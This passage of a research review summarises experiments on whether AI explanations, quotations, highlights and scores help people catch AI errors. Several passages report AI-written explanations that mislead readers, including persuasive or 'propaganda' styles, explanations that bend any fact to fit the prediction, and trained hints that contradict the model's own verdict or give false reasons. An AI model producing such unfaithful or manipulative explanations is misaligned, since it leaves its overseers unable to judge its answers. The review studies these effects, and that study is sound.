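The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. The researchers had expected uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance, but there was no clear sign of this, and some participants found them confusing. People who had an explanation were much less likely to open every document, yet they accepted wrong verdicts about as often as people who had none. The explanations seem to have worked as a summary that saved effort without making people's judgements better or worse.

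All three groups could open the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped. The share of wrong verdicts that people used here (36%) is not directly comparable with the share of wrong answers that people accepted in Kim and colleagues' experiment (roughly 77%). Participants here could choose to do more research instead of using the AI's verdict, which let them avoid committing to an answer even if they had not noticed a mistake.

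The researchers chose this wording after a pilot in which people had to label each claim true or false. With no time limit, participants tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. This suggests that people will use evidence when it is easily available, at least when a researcher is watching. In the main experiment, participants reported relying on the evidence for 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else on the screen.

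Participants could not always judge how good the evidence was, because the researchers had removed the names of its sources. Some trusted a document more if it contained statistics, although a number from an unknown source proves very little. If people treat numbers as a sign of quality, an AI could mislead them with evidence as well as with arguments.

### Quotations with and without the AI's reasoning

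Unlike *Show me the evidence*, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) included a group that had no help from the AI. Participants judged whether individual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The help came from an AI fact-checker that the researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had trained to work in steps. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. Each step produces separate text, so the researchers could show some pieces and hide others.

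The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average person working alone. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on a verdict as its confidence. They then compared the aids on the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower. The AI was right only 60.5% of the time on these sentences.

Ten groups of about 72 people received different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Everyone could also search the web, so they could check each sentence if they were willing to put in the work. The table shows three of the groups. The 45% comes from applying the accuracy formula to that group's other two figures.

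| Shown to participants | Overall accuracy | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only aid that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. With the reasoning and verdicts added, people did even better when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than with no help. Jain and colleagues count such a drop below unaided accuracy as overreliance.

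Overreliance was significant only when participants saw a verdict with either supporting reasoning or a confidence score. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict caused significant overreliance. An explanation may therefore be less risky when people have to reach the conclusion themselves, although some of these results were close to significance.

The case for showing only quotations is also weaker than it looks in the table. People who saw only quotations were significantly more accurate than those who saw verdicts with confidence scores, but not significantly more accurate than the groups that saw reasoning. The test used sentences on which the AI was unsure, so its reasoning was wrong far more often than usual. The AI's quotations may still be accurate and relevant when it is wrong, which Jain and colleagues suggest as a reason the quotations did no harm.

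Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This prevented overreliance, but people were no more accurate than with no help. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the material.

In a further test, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Higher pay had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. The results may differ because anyone who carefully traces a path through a maze will find any wall that blocks it, while a careful reader can still miss the flaw in a plausible argument about an unfamiliar subject.

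The benefit of quotations also faded with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and people were significantly less accurate with the full output with confidence scores than with no help. The quotations may have helped at first because they spared people searches that they later learned to do well themselves.

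Jain and colleagues achieved complementary performance by dividing the work. They used the AI's answer for sentences where its confidence was high, and had several people who were shown quotations vote on each of the others. This gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the 91.3% is probably slightly too high. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined human and AI judgements on a wider range of tasks and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

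*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested reasons without sources, using judgements from 416 people on eight datasets. Some people saw up to three possible answers from a language model in random order, each with a short rationale. On one set of factual questions, the majority answers of groups who saw these suggestions were 26.3 percentage points less accurate than those of unaided groups. Across all eight datasets, unaided groups correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that the model alone got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups who saw the suggestions.

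Part of this drop may be due to poor suggestions, which the model wrote without web search. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so they cannot be sure that the suggestions caused the difference. But even a correct suggestion does not help much if nothing on the screen shows which answer is true. When the model's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another.

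### Better explanations or material to compare

These experiments provide little evidence on whether marking or describing is better. Only Ki and colleagues compared the two, and their participants could not read the marked text. There is stronger evidence that people benefit from material they can compare with the AI's output. Backtranslations, sources and quotations all made people more accurate overall, and none made them worse at catching the AI's errors.

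The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment may have helped only because they replaced the AI's verdict, since the people who saw them did not see a verdict. That explanation does not fit Kim and colleagues' experiment, where sources improved error recovery even though people always saw Theta's answer. Quotations selected by an AI may also not be neutral, because the AI can choose ones that all support the same answer. This would reveal its verdict much as one-sided highlights do.

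Whether to add an explanation depends partly on how often the AI is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the explanation would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. The same calculation gives about 74% for the reasoning and verdicts in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

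Many AI systems are more accurate than that, including Jain and colleagues' fact-checker on the full set of sentences. They found that some fuller aids worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. An explanation can therefore be the better choice for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but it would be a bad choice for someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because it would make them miss more.

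Tying the explanation closely to the material may avoid this trade-off. The verdict explanations in *Show me the evidence* referred to specific passages that the reader could open on the same screen, and they did not significantly increase overreliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from a separate search tool, Perplexity, so readers had no indication of which link to open to check a particular sentence. Highlights can also tie an AI's answer to the facts in a question.

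A direct test would give all participants the same explanation and sources, but give only half of them references linking each sentence to its supporting passage. If these references help, participants who have them should catch more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers.

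## Experiments on checking a language model's reasoning

Worked answers to maths problems are a good test of whether it helps to link an explanation to its material, because readers can usually check them using only the facts in the question and the steps in the answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave everyone the same reasoning but showed only some people coloured links between it and the question. People with the links caught fewer errors.

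### Colour, layout and the search for a wrong step

HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought. A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes on the way to an answer. With HoT, the model first copies out the question and tags the facts it treats as essential. It then writes its reasoning, with matching tags around the phrases that use those facts. A short program turns the tags into colours, so a price in the reasoning has the same colour as that price in the question. The reasoning works like a phenomenon-describing explanation because it states how the facts lead to the answer, and the colours add feature highlighting.

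Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers were right. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong, and the questions were school arithmetic and reading comprehension. One group saw the coloured version and the other saw the same words without colour. Participants had up to two minutes for each answer and could not use scratch paper.

| Reasoning shown | Average time | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
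|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Highlighted | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |

People who saw the highlights accepted about 45% of the wrong answers, while people who saw plain text accepted 28%. The highlights probably reduced accuracy on wrong answers, but the rise in accuracy on right answers could easily be chance. The fall is about 2.6 times its standard error and the rise about 0.9 times, assuming the two groups were about equal in size and the published spreads describe differences between participants.

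The scoring may exaggerate both differences. When someone ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a judgement of "incorrect", which counted as accurate if the model's answer was wrong and as a mistake if it was right. People given plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

Two of the errors people missed suggest how the highlights misled them. In one, a football report mentioned three field goals in the last quarter, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". In the other, a fog bank took 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The model used the right facts and correctly set up the multiplication, 17 by 241, but gave the result as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights show where a fact came from, but not whether the model left one out or did the sum correctly. A reader who sees that the numbers match the question may feel the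 checking is already done.

Nguyen and colleagues used the accuracy formula to estimate how highlights would affect people's accuracy on 17 standard tests, where the models were mostly right. Accuracy would rise by an estimated 3.3 percentage points on average, but it would fall for all five models on one test of spatial reasoning, where the models did worse. Part of the estimated gain comes from the models answering more questions correctly when they added the tags, rather than from people's checking.

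If the answers were equally good in both formats, the highlights would raise overall accuracy only when the model was right more than about 75% of the time. Above about 78%, people would score higher by accepting every answer unread. For someone who cares about overall accuracy and not about catching errors or saving time, the highlights are therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures.

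Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, also coloured the facts, but their participants caught more errors. They tested 125 undergraduates on solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each student saw one of four formats:

- plain reasoning text
- text that appeared one step at a time, with a different colour for each quantity
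- pseudo-code, which sets out each calculation like a line of a computer program
- a diagram with boxes for the quantities and arrows for the calculations between them.

The last three formats also had a summary of the facts beside the solution and buttons for moving through the steps. Students judged ten solutions and had to identify the faulty step in any they thought were wrong.

| Format | Accuracy | Found the faulty step | Average time |
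|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three new formats were significantly better than plain text for judging solutions and finding the faulty step. They did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for accuracy, fault-finding and time, probably because of a copying error, so the separate comparisons between formats are safer to rely on.

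Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The accuracy figures could therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to call solutions wrong. The fault-finding results are better evidence, because each solution had four to seven steps and a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment can't show much about whether the new formats also made people reject correct solutions.

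Several differences could explain why highlighting accompanied better error detection here and worse detection in the HoT experiment. Zhou and colleagues' students had to find the faulty step, which gave them a reason to check each one, and they had no time limit. The display also separated the steps, while HoT coloured facts within continuous text. The kind of error may also matter, since Zhou and colleagues used solutions with planted errors, most of which a reader could find by checking one step at a time, while some of the natural errors in the HoT experiment were omissions. An experimenter could test whether the task made the difference by asking people to find the faulty step in HoT answers.

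The diagram contained the same reasoning as the text, so its advantage came from how it presented the steps or from the added summary and controls. This fits the cost-benefit account, as did the drawn path in the maze experiments. The students could have solved these problems themselves, so they could recognize a correct step. A diagram of an argument about an unfamiliar subject might be just as easy to follow but no easier to judge than text.

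### Explanations that discuss every option

Many explanations are prose arguments, without arithmetic steps that a reader can recalculate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The 80 participants were university students, mostly in science and technology, who earned money for each right answer. They answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six.

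One group saw only the AI's answer. The other groups also saw either ChatGPT-5's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or ChatGPT-5's estimate of how likely each option was to be right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right when the AI is right | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
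| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The accuracy in the last row matches the formula: 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. Of the 24-point gain over showing the answer alone, about 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Most of the written explanations in earlier experiments raised acceptance of right answers but lowered error recovery, so improving both is unusual.

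The gain in overall accuracy was significant compared with each of the other three groups. The evidence on error recovery is weaker because it depends on only four questions. With 20 people in each group, participants corrected the AI 38 of 80 times with its explanation and 22 of 80 times without one. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test result for error recovery as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Although people with the explanation were more accurate than the AI's 60%, nobody answered the questions unaided, so the experiment can't confirm complementary performance.

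Cohen and colleagues' other task was a set of visual puzzles, in which people choose one of eight panels to complete a pattern of shapes. In the first of two experiments, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

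In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Students without AI help scored 24.6%, while the groups shown the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding written explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the answer did not significantly improve scores. Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

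Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose explanations suit verbal questions better than visual puzzles. That is plausible, but the explanations also differed in what they covered. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the best choice and a few lines of supporting logic. For the law-school questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options. When ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option, participants probably also saw a sentence or two about the right one and could compare the two. This extra material may not be enough by itself to improve accuracy, though. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who saw arguments for both verdicts were no more accurate than people with no help.

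### Explanations that defend one answer

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested written explanations that argued only for the AI's prediction. The 320 online participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a student would pass a class. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or what the prompt called "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

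Explanations made people follow the AI more often, but the increase was clearly significant only for the neutral style. It was smaller for the persuasive style and smallest for the propaganda. A later analysis suggested that much of the increase came from accepting wrong predictions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would raise reliance and lower accuracy, but it did neither, and the overblown language may have put people off.

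The sample explanations show how easily GPT-4o could make facts fit its prediction. One profile described a manager who worked only 28 hours a week, which might suggest a lower income. In the neutral explanation, GPT-4o discounted the short hours because executives often receive bonuses. In the persuasive one, it wrote that they might mean a high hourly wage. Another profile described a student whose parents had only finished high school. GPT-4o presented their education as an obstacle in one explanation and as a sign that the family valued education in another, but predicted a pass in both. If a model can use almost any fact to support its answer, readers cannot tell from the argument which answers are wrong.

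The explanations may have helped on the law-school questions and not on the income predictions mainly because a law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find a flaw in the reasoning. A short profile does not contain enough information to determine what someone earns, and an explanation that only rearranges the profile adds none. The verifiability account predicts this difference.

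The two studies differ in other ways too. ChatGPT-5 discussed every option, while GPT-4o defended one. Only the law-school participants earned more for right answers. ChatGPT-5 is also newer, so its explanations may have been better. The persuasion study found similar differences between the three styles in later models' explanations, but it did not test those explanations on people.

The kind of question probably isn't the whole explanation. The persuasion study cites another experiment with LSAT questions, in which a language model's help raised people's accuracy by 10%. However, when the model was right half the time, people with its help did 4% worse than the model alone. To test how much it matters that an explanation covers all the options, an experimenter could give one group of LSAT participants an argument for the AI's answer and another group an equally long explanation that discussed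 all four options.

Explanations can also make people too confident in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a language model's accuracy when they read its explanations. Zhu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that even explanations that add no useful information can increase confidence in wrong answers. This is consistent with the first puzzle experiment, in which confidence ratings rose when accuracy did not.

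Longer explanations might have a stronger effect, but length is hard to separate from style. The persuasion study cites research in which asking a language model for different persuasive styles also changed the length of its text, and limiting that length could make the text less persuasive. The study's own three styles had similar average word counts, so length probably does not explain why people relied most on the neutral one.

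### Measuring whether reasoning exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues measure error verifiability with a score called *balanced verifiability*. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the reasoning. They then calculate the rater's accuracy with the reasoning in each group and average the four results.

In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

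| AI's answer | Judgement without the reasoning | Number of cases | Judged correctly with the reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | correct | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| right | mistaken | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| wrong | correct | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| wrong | mistaken | 12 | 3 | 25% |

The rater judges 82 of the 100 answers correctly with the reasoning, but the balanced score is only (95 + 80 + 75 + 25) / 4 ≈ 69%. The 12 cases in the last row count for a quarter of the score, so the errors the rater misses there lower it a lot. Someone who ignored the reasoning and repeated every first judgement would score 50%, the same as someone who accepted every answer.

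Zhu and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helped 19 undergraduates judge its answers to 40 competition-style maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without the reasoning and eight different answers with it. Accuracy was 83.6% without the reasoning and 80.9% with it, a difference of four judgements out of 152, which is far too small to show that the reasoning did harm. There was no sign of a benefit either, perhaps because the students knew enough maths to check most answers themselves.

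The other results on balanced verifiability come from using language models as raters. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge answers from seven language models on five tests of maths and factual knowledge. The more accurate models did not score higher on balanced verifiability, and the most accurate tended to be among the lowest. The scores differed mostly in how well the raters judged wrong answers.

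The raters also had more trouble spotting a model's errors after developers had trained it on people's preferences. Before this training, raters who saw one small model's reasoning on grade-school maths problems caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that a rater had missed without it. After the training, they caught 60.2%. Smoother prose may be the reason, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, but better models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be harder to spot whatever the explanation. Sorting the cases by the rater's first judgement allows for some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all of it.

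How far these results apply to people is uncertain. On the 40 maths problems, the model raters agreed with the students moderately well when both saw the reasoning. But when the model raters had to judge without working through the problem first, seeing the reasoning raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, while it did not improve the students' accuracy. In their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues therefore let the model raters think before making the first judgement, which brought their results closer to the students'.

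Models may also be poor substitutes for people in tests of layout. Rewriting solutions to grade-school problems as numbered steps lowered the models' balanced score by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, while Zhou and colleagues' students did better with separated steps, although the students also had colours and a summary. Nguyen and colleagues also tested HoT with language models as judges, and some models caught more errors with the highlights while others caught fewer.

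### Adding the result of a separate check

Zhu and colleagues found two ways to raise the balanced score, both of which added information that the original reasoning lacked. For maths, a model compared an answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the reasoning to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 2.4 to 8.3 percentage points. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation flagged the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 2.6 to 8.6 points. Softening the wording of answers in which the model had less confidence made little difference, because its confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong. The raters in these experiments were also models.

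*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on people. It studied AI systems that answer questions about images for users who cannot see the images, such as blind people. These users cannot compare an explanation with the image, so the researchers gave them the results of two automatic checks.

One check, *visual fidelity*, measures how accurately the explanation describes the image. A language model turns the explanation's claims about the image into yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o answers them from the image. The score is the share of claims that GPT-4o confirms.

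The other gives a *contrastiveness* score, which measures whether the explanation supports the AI's answer more than the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the possible answers, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one. The score is the support for the AI's answer divided by the total support for all the answers.

In the paper's example, an AI has to say what time of day a photograph shows, and wrongly answers "noon" instead of "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock and claims that the shadows show the sun at its highest point. The visual fidelity score is 0.50 because the image does not confirm all of this. The explanation never gives the time on the clock, so it supports "afternoon" almost as well as "noon". Support is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, so the contrastiveness score is 0.98 / 1.71 ≈ 0.57. Multiplying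 the two scores gives about 0.29, which provides a warning that readers could not get from the confident explanation.

He and colleagues tested the scores on questions from two datasets, with 30 online participants for each dataset and type of score. Participants saw the question, the AI's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. On one dataset, showing the product of the two scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over showing only the explanation. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 15.4 points, and the share of right answers they rejected fell by 5.3 points.

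Random scores did not help as much, so the benefit did not come only from seeing a number. Participants did about as well when the researchers swapped the names of the scores or called them the AI's confidence, which suggests that they did not need to understand what the scores measured. They may have accepted answers with high scores and rejected those with low ones without using the explanation. He and colleagues left out "unsure" responses when they calculated accuracy, so some of the improvement could also come from people declining to judge difficult cases.

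Replacing the scores with words had mixed results. A list of which visual details GPT-4o had confirmed worked slightly better than the visual fidelity score. But people were less accurate with a description of which other answers the explanation might support than with the contrastiveness score. The list is easier to use because an unconfirmed detail counts against the explanation, while a reader who learns that two answers are possible still has to choose between them.

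These scores help only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Across the versions He and colleagues tried, how closely a score matched the AI's actual accuracy explained about 60% of the variation in how well people judged the answers. But on photographs and questions from blind people, the combined score was slightly lower on average for GPT-4o's right answers than for its wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to an answer key that marked some valid answers wrong.

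## Explanations trained on records of human decisions

Shu and colleagues recorded how people responded to thousands of explanations, then trained a language model to write ones that led people to the right answer. This changed the content of the explanations, whereas He and colleagues added a score to explanations that a model had already written. Shu and colleagues' experiment shows how much content matters when all the explanations have the same format.

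Participants read a short social media post and judged whether a person or an AI had written it. Below the post were two to six hints, each beginning with "Look for". Each hint named a pattern, such as informal phrasing, and usually quoted an example from the post. The researchers left out any verdict because they worried that it would sway people towards the AI's judgment. The hints are therefore only half of a phenomenon-describing explanation, since participants had to decide for themselves whether each pattern suggested a person or an AI.

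People wrote half of the 4,520 posts. A language model wrote the other half by summarising a post and then turning the summary into a new post of a set length. Its instructions were to sound like a real Reddit user and avoid giveaways such as bullet points and emojis.

### How the training works

Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families wrote hints for 2,712 of the posts, and people made 21,263 decisions using them. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Depending on which model wrote the hints, people correctly judged 56–66% of the human-written posts but only 37–47% of the AI-written ones.

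The researchers then trained a simulator on these decisions. Given a post and its hints, the simulator estimates how likely a person is to answer "human" or "AI". It predicts people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, wrote eight sets of hints for each post in a separate batch. The reward for each set was

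reward = log S(y | x, e) − 0.001·n.

Here x is the post, e is the set of hints, and y is the true answer, "human" or "AI". S(y | x, e) is the simulator's estimate of the probability that someone who reads x and e will answer y, and n is the length of the hints in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A further penalty kept Qwen from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

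The logarithm in the reward makes training focus on avoiding hints that badly mislead people. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.3 adds about 1.1 to the reward, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only about 0.3. Every 100 tokens added to a hint lowers the reward by 0.1, so a longer hint is rewarded only if it improves the probability of a right answer enough to offset that penalty.

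Qwen saw only the post, and the true answer affected it only through the reward. It therefore had to learn both which features go with AI authorship and how people react to hints about them. The reward doesn't require hints to be faithful, so a hint that leads people to the right answer earns the full reward even if it has nothing to do with how Qwen would judge the post.

### Results on posts and political speeches

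In the final test, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts, half of them AI-written. Shu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to see either no hints or one of six kinds of hints. The percentages in the table are estimates that allow for differences between participants and between posts.

| Hints shown | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
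| None | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary hints from untrained Qwen | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| Untrained Qwen, given examples of helpful and misleading hints | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Trained on which hints people prefer | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained to classify posts correctly | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Trained on a language model's simulated decisions | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Trained on human decisions | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

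Ordinary hints mostly made people answer "human" more often, regardless of who had written the post. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points on human-written posts and lowered it by three on AI-written ones. Hints trained on human decisions raised accuracy on both kinds of post. Nearly three-quarters of their advantage over the next-best hints came from AI-written posts, where accuracy was 12.5 points higher.

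The 12.6-point gap between ordinary and trained hints is larger than many of the gaps between formats in earlier experiments, such as the six-point gap between text and saliency maps when the advice about chest X-rays was wrong. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any study that compares two formats using only one way of writing each, because better explanations in the losing format might have reversed the outcome.

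The design has some weaknesses. The seven conditions were not all online at the same time, and participants could stop whenever they liked. Some groups were small, and only 38 people saw hints from the untrained model that had examples. The comparison with the next-best hints is more reliable because each of those groups had more than 300 people.

The simulator also overestimated the benefit. It predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with the trained hints, but their actual accuracy was 63.7% before statistical adjustment. Such shortfalls are common when a model trains against a predictor, because the training favours outputs that the predictor overrates as well as outputs that work.

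In a second experiment, participants judged whether speeches from the US Congress were by Democrats or Republicans. The researchers collected another 11,615 decisions, trained a new simulator and tested 480 people on 300 new speeches. Accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with hints from an untrained Qwen that had seen examples, and 61.7% with hints from the trained Qwen. The method therefore works on more than one subject, but it needed thousands of new human decisions for the second.

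### One phrase that points both ways

An AI wrote the new-job post. The two hints about it point in opposite directions, but both are true, because "pumped but pretty nervous too" is emotive and neatly balanced. Readers can confirm either hint in a few seconds, but this does not tell them who wrote the post. They also have to assume that emotion suggests a person or that balance suggests an AI, and only the second assumption leads to the right answer.

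In another AI-written post, a student asks for help with building a computer processor and adds, "I'm not looking for someone to do the project for me". The hints trained on human decisions describe this as a carefully balanced disclaimer. The hints trained on preferences describe nearly the same words as a sign of the ethical self-awareness common among genuine students. A highlight on the sentence would have looked the same in both cases, so any difference in how people read it must come from the description.

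Ordinary hints may mislead because they draw attention to features that people already associate with human writing. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) studied 4,600 people who judged whether online profiles were AI-written. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50–52% of the time. They took first-person words and family topics as signs of a human author, although neither was significantly more common in human-written profiles. A simple rule based only on nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time. The AI-written profiles came from older models, but many of the ordinary hints in the 2026 experiment pointed to similar features, such as "I'm" and expressions of worry.

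Some people know what to look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five frequent users of language models who, without any training, could judge whether AI wrote an article. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The near-chance results therefore describe general readers of short texts, and a good hint could point to real evidence.

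### Whether the hints give the answer away

If the hidden-verdict account is right, people follow whichever answer the hints favour. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the hints by the answer they favoured, without showing it the posts. Among hints for AI-written posts, 81.4% of those trained on human decisions favoured AI, compared with fewer than 40% of every other kind.

The direction made a large difference. On AI-written posts, people were right 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed towards AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a human. These two figures apparently come from the first round of decisions, before any training. If people responded to the trained hints in the same way, their accuracy on AI-written posts should have been

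0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% ≈ 60.1%.

The actual figure was 60.8%. The training seems to have helped mainly by making the hints point to the correct answer more often, with little sign that it made people better at telling good hints from bad ones. The calculation is rough because GPT-5.4's sorting was exploratory and the figures cover only AI-written posts, but it fits the hidden-verdict account well.

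Participants sometimes went against the trained hints. Always following them would have produced 81.4% accuracy on the AI-written posts, some 20 points higher than the participants scored. Nearly one in five sets of trained hints for these posts were wrong, and the participants' caution did little to protect them in those cases. Their accuracy was 37.3% when the hints were wrong, lower than the 45.4% that people scored on AI-written posts with no hints.

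Hints can reasonably point towards an answer if that answer is usually right. It is harder to justify using hints when a verdict is available. Shu and colleagues don't report how often the model that wrote the best hints would be right on its own, but the Qwen model they trained to classify posts was right 85.6% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than people with the best hints. Showing people a verdict might not close that gap, though, since Lai and Tan's participants stayed far below the classifier's accuracy even when they saw its verdict.

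No group in the 2026 experiment saw a plain verdict. A useful extra condition would replace each set of trained hints with one word, "human" or "AI", whichever the hints suggest. If people did just as well with the single word, the descriptions would add nothing to accuracy beyond the verdict.

### Why other training goals helped less

The model trained to classify posts shows that a model can reach the right answer without writing useful hints. It wrote its hints before its verdict and was rewarded only for the verdict. Participants saw the hints but not the verdict, and were right 54.7% of the time.

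For many AI-written posts, the model's hints must have contradicted its verdict. If half the posts behind the 85.6% figure were AI-written, the model was right about at least 71% of those. But fewer than 40% of its hints for AI-written posts pointed towards AI. So for at least three in ten of these posts, the model correctly answered "AI" after listing features that suggest a human. Those hints cannot have faithfully explained the verdict, and they would also have misled readers.

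Training on people's preferences produced hints that people liked but that did little to help them. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of hint sets and trained a reward model to predict which set people would prefer. The resulting hints beat untrained ones in 62.2% of direct comparisons, but people's accuracy with them was only 54.0%.

People's choices contained almost no information about which hints were helpful. When a post was AI-written and only one of the two sets of hints pointed towards AI, with the other pointing towards a human, people preferred the correct set 50.8% of the time. When one set was at least 50 words longer than the other, they chose the longer set 58.7% of the time.

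The preferred hints also tended to include the reason that the format left out. According to one hint for the post about the processor, the post's mixed emotions would be difficult for current language models to imitate. That hint was much closer to a full phenomenon-describing explanation than the best hints were, but a language model had written the post. A false reason may be worse than no reason, because it answers the one question that readers would otherwise have had to think about.

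The hints that produced the second-highest accuracy were made with the same method as the best ones, but with a language model in place of the human participants. With the original hints, the model was right 76.4% of the time and people 51.3%. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI-written text. If so, training on its decisions would reward hints that work for a reader who hardly needs them. Training on human decisions instead raised accuracy by another 8.6 points, which is a reason to be wary of testing explanations on models alone.

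### Whether people learned to do the task

The evidence suggests that people with the trained hints may only have been following good directions, rather than getting better at recognising AI writing. Across all conditions, accuracy did not rise significantly as people judged more posts, and the estimated change over ten posts was only about half a percentage point. This is a weak test of the trained hints because it combines all seven groups and the average participant judged only about 12 posts. A later test without hints would have been a better measure of whether people had learned.

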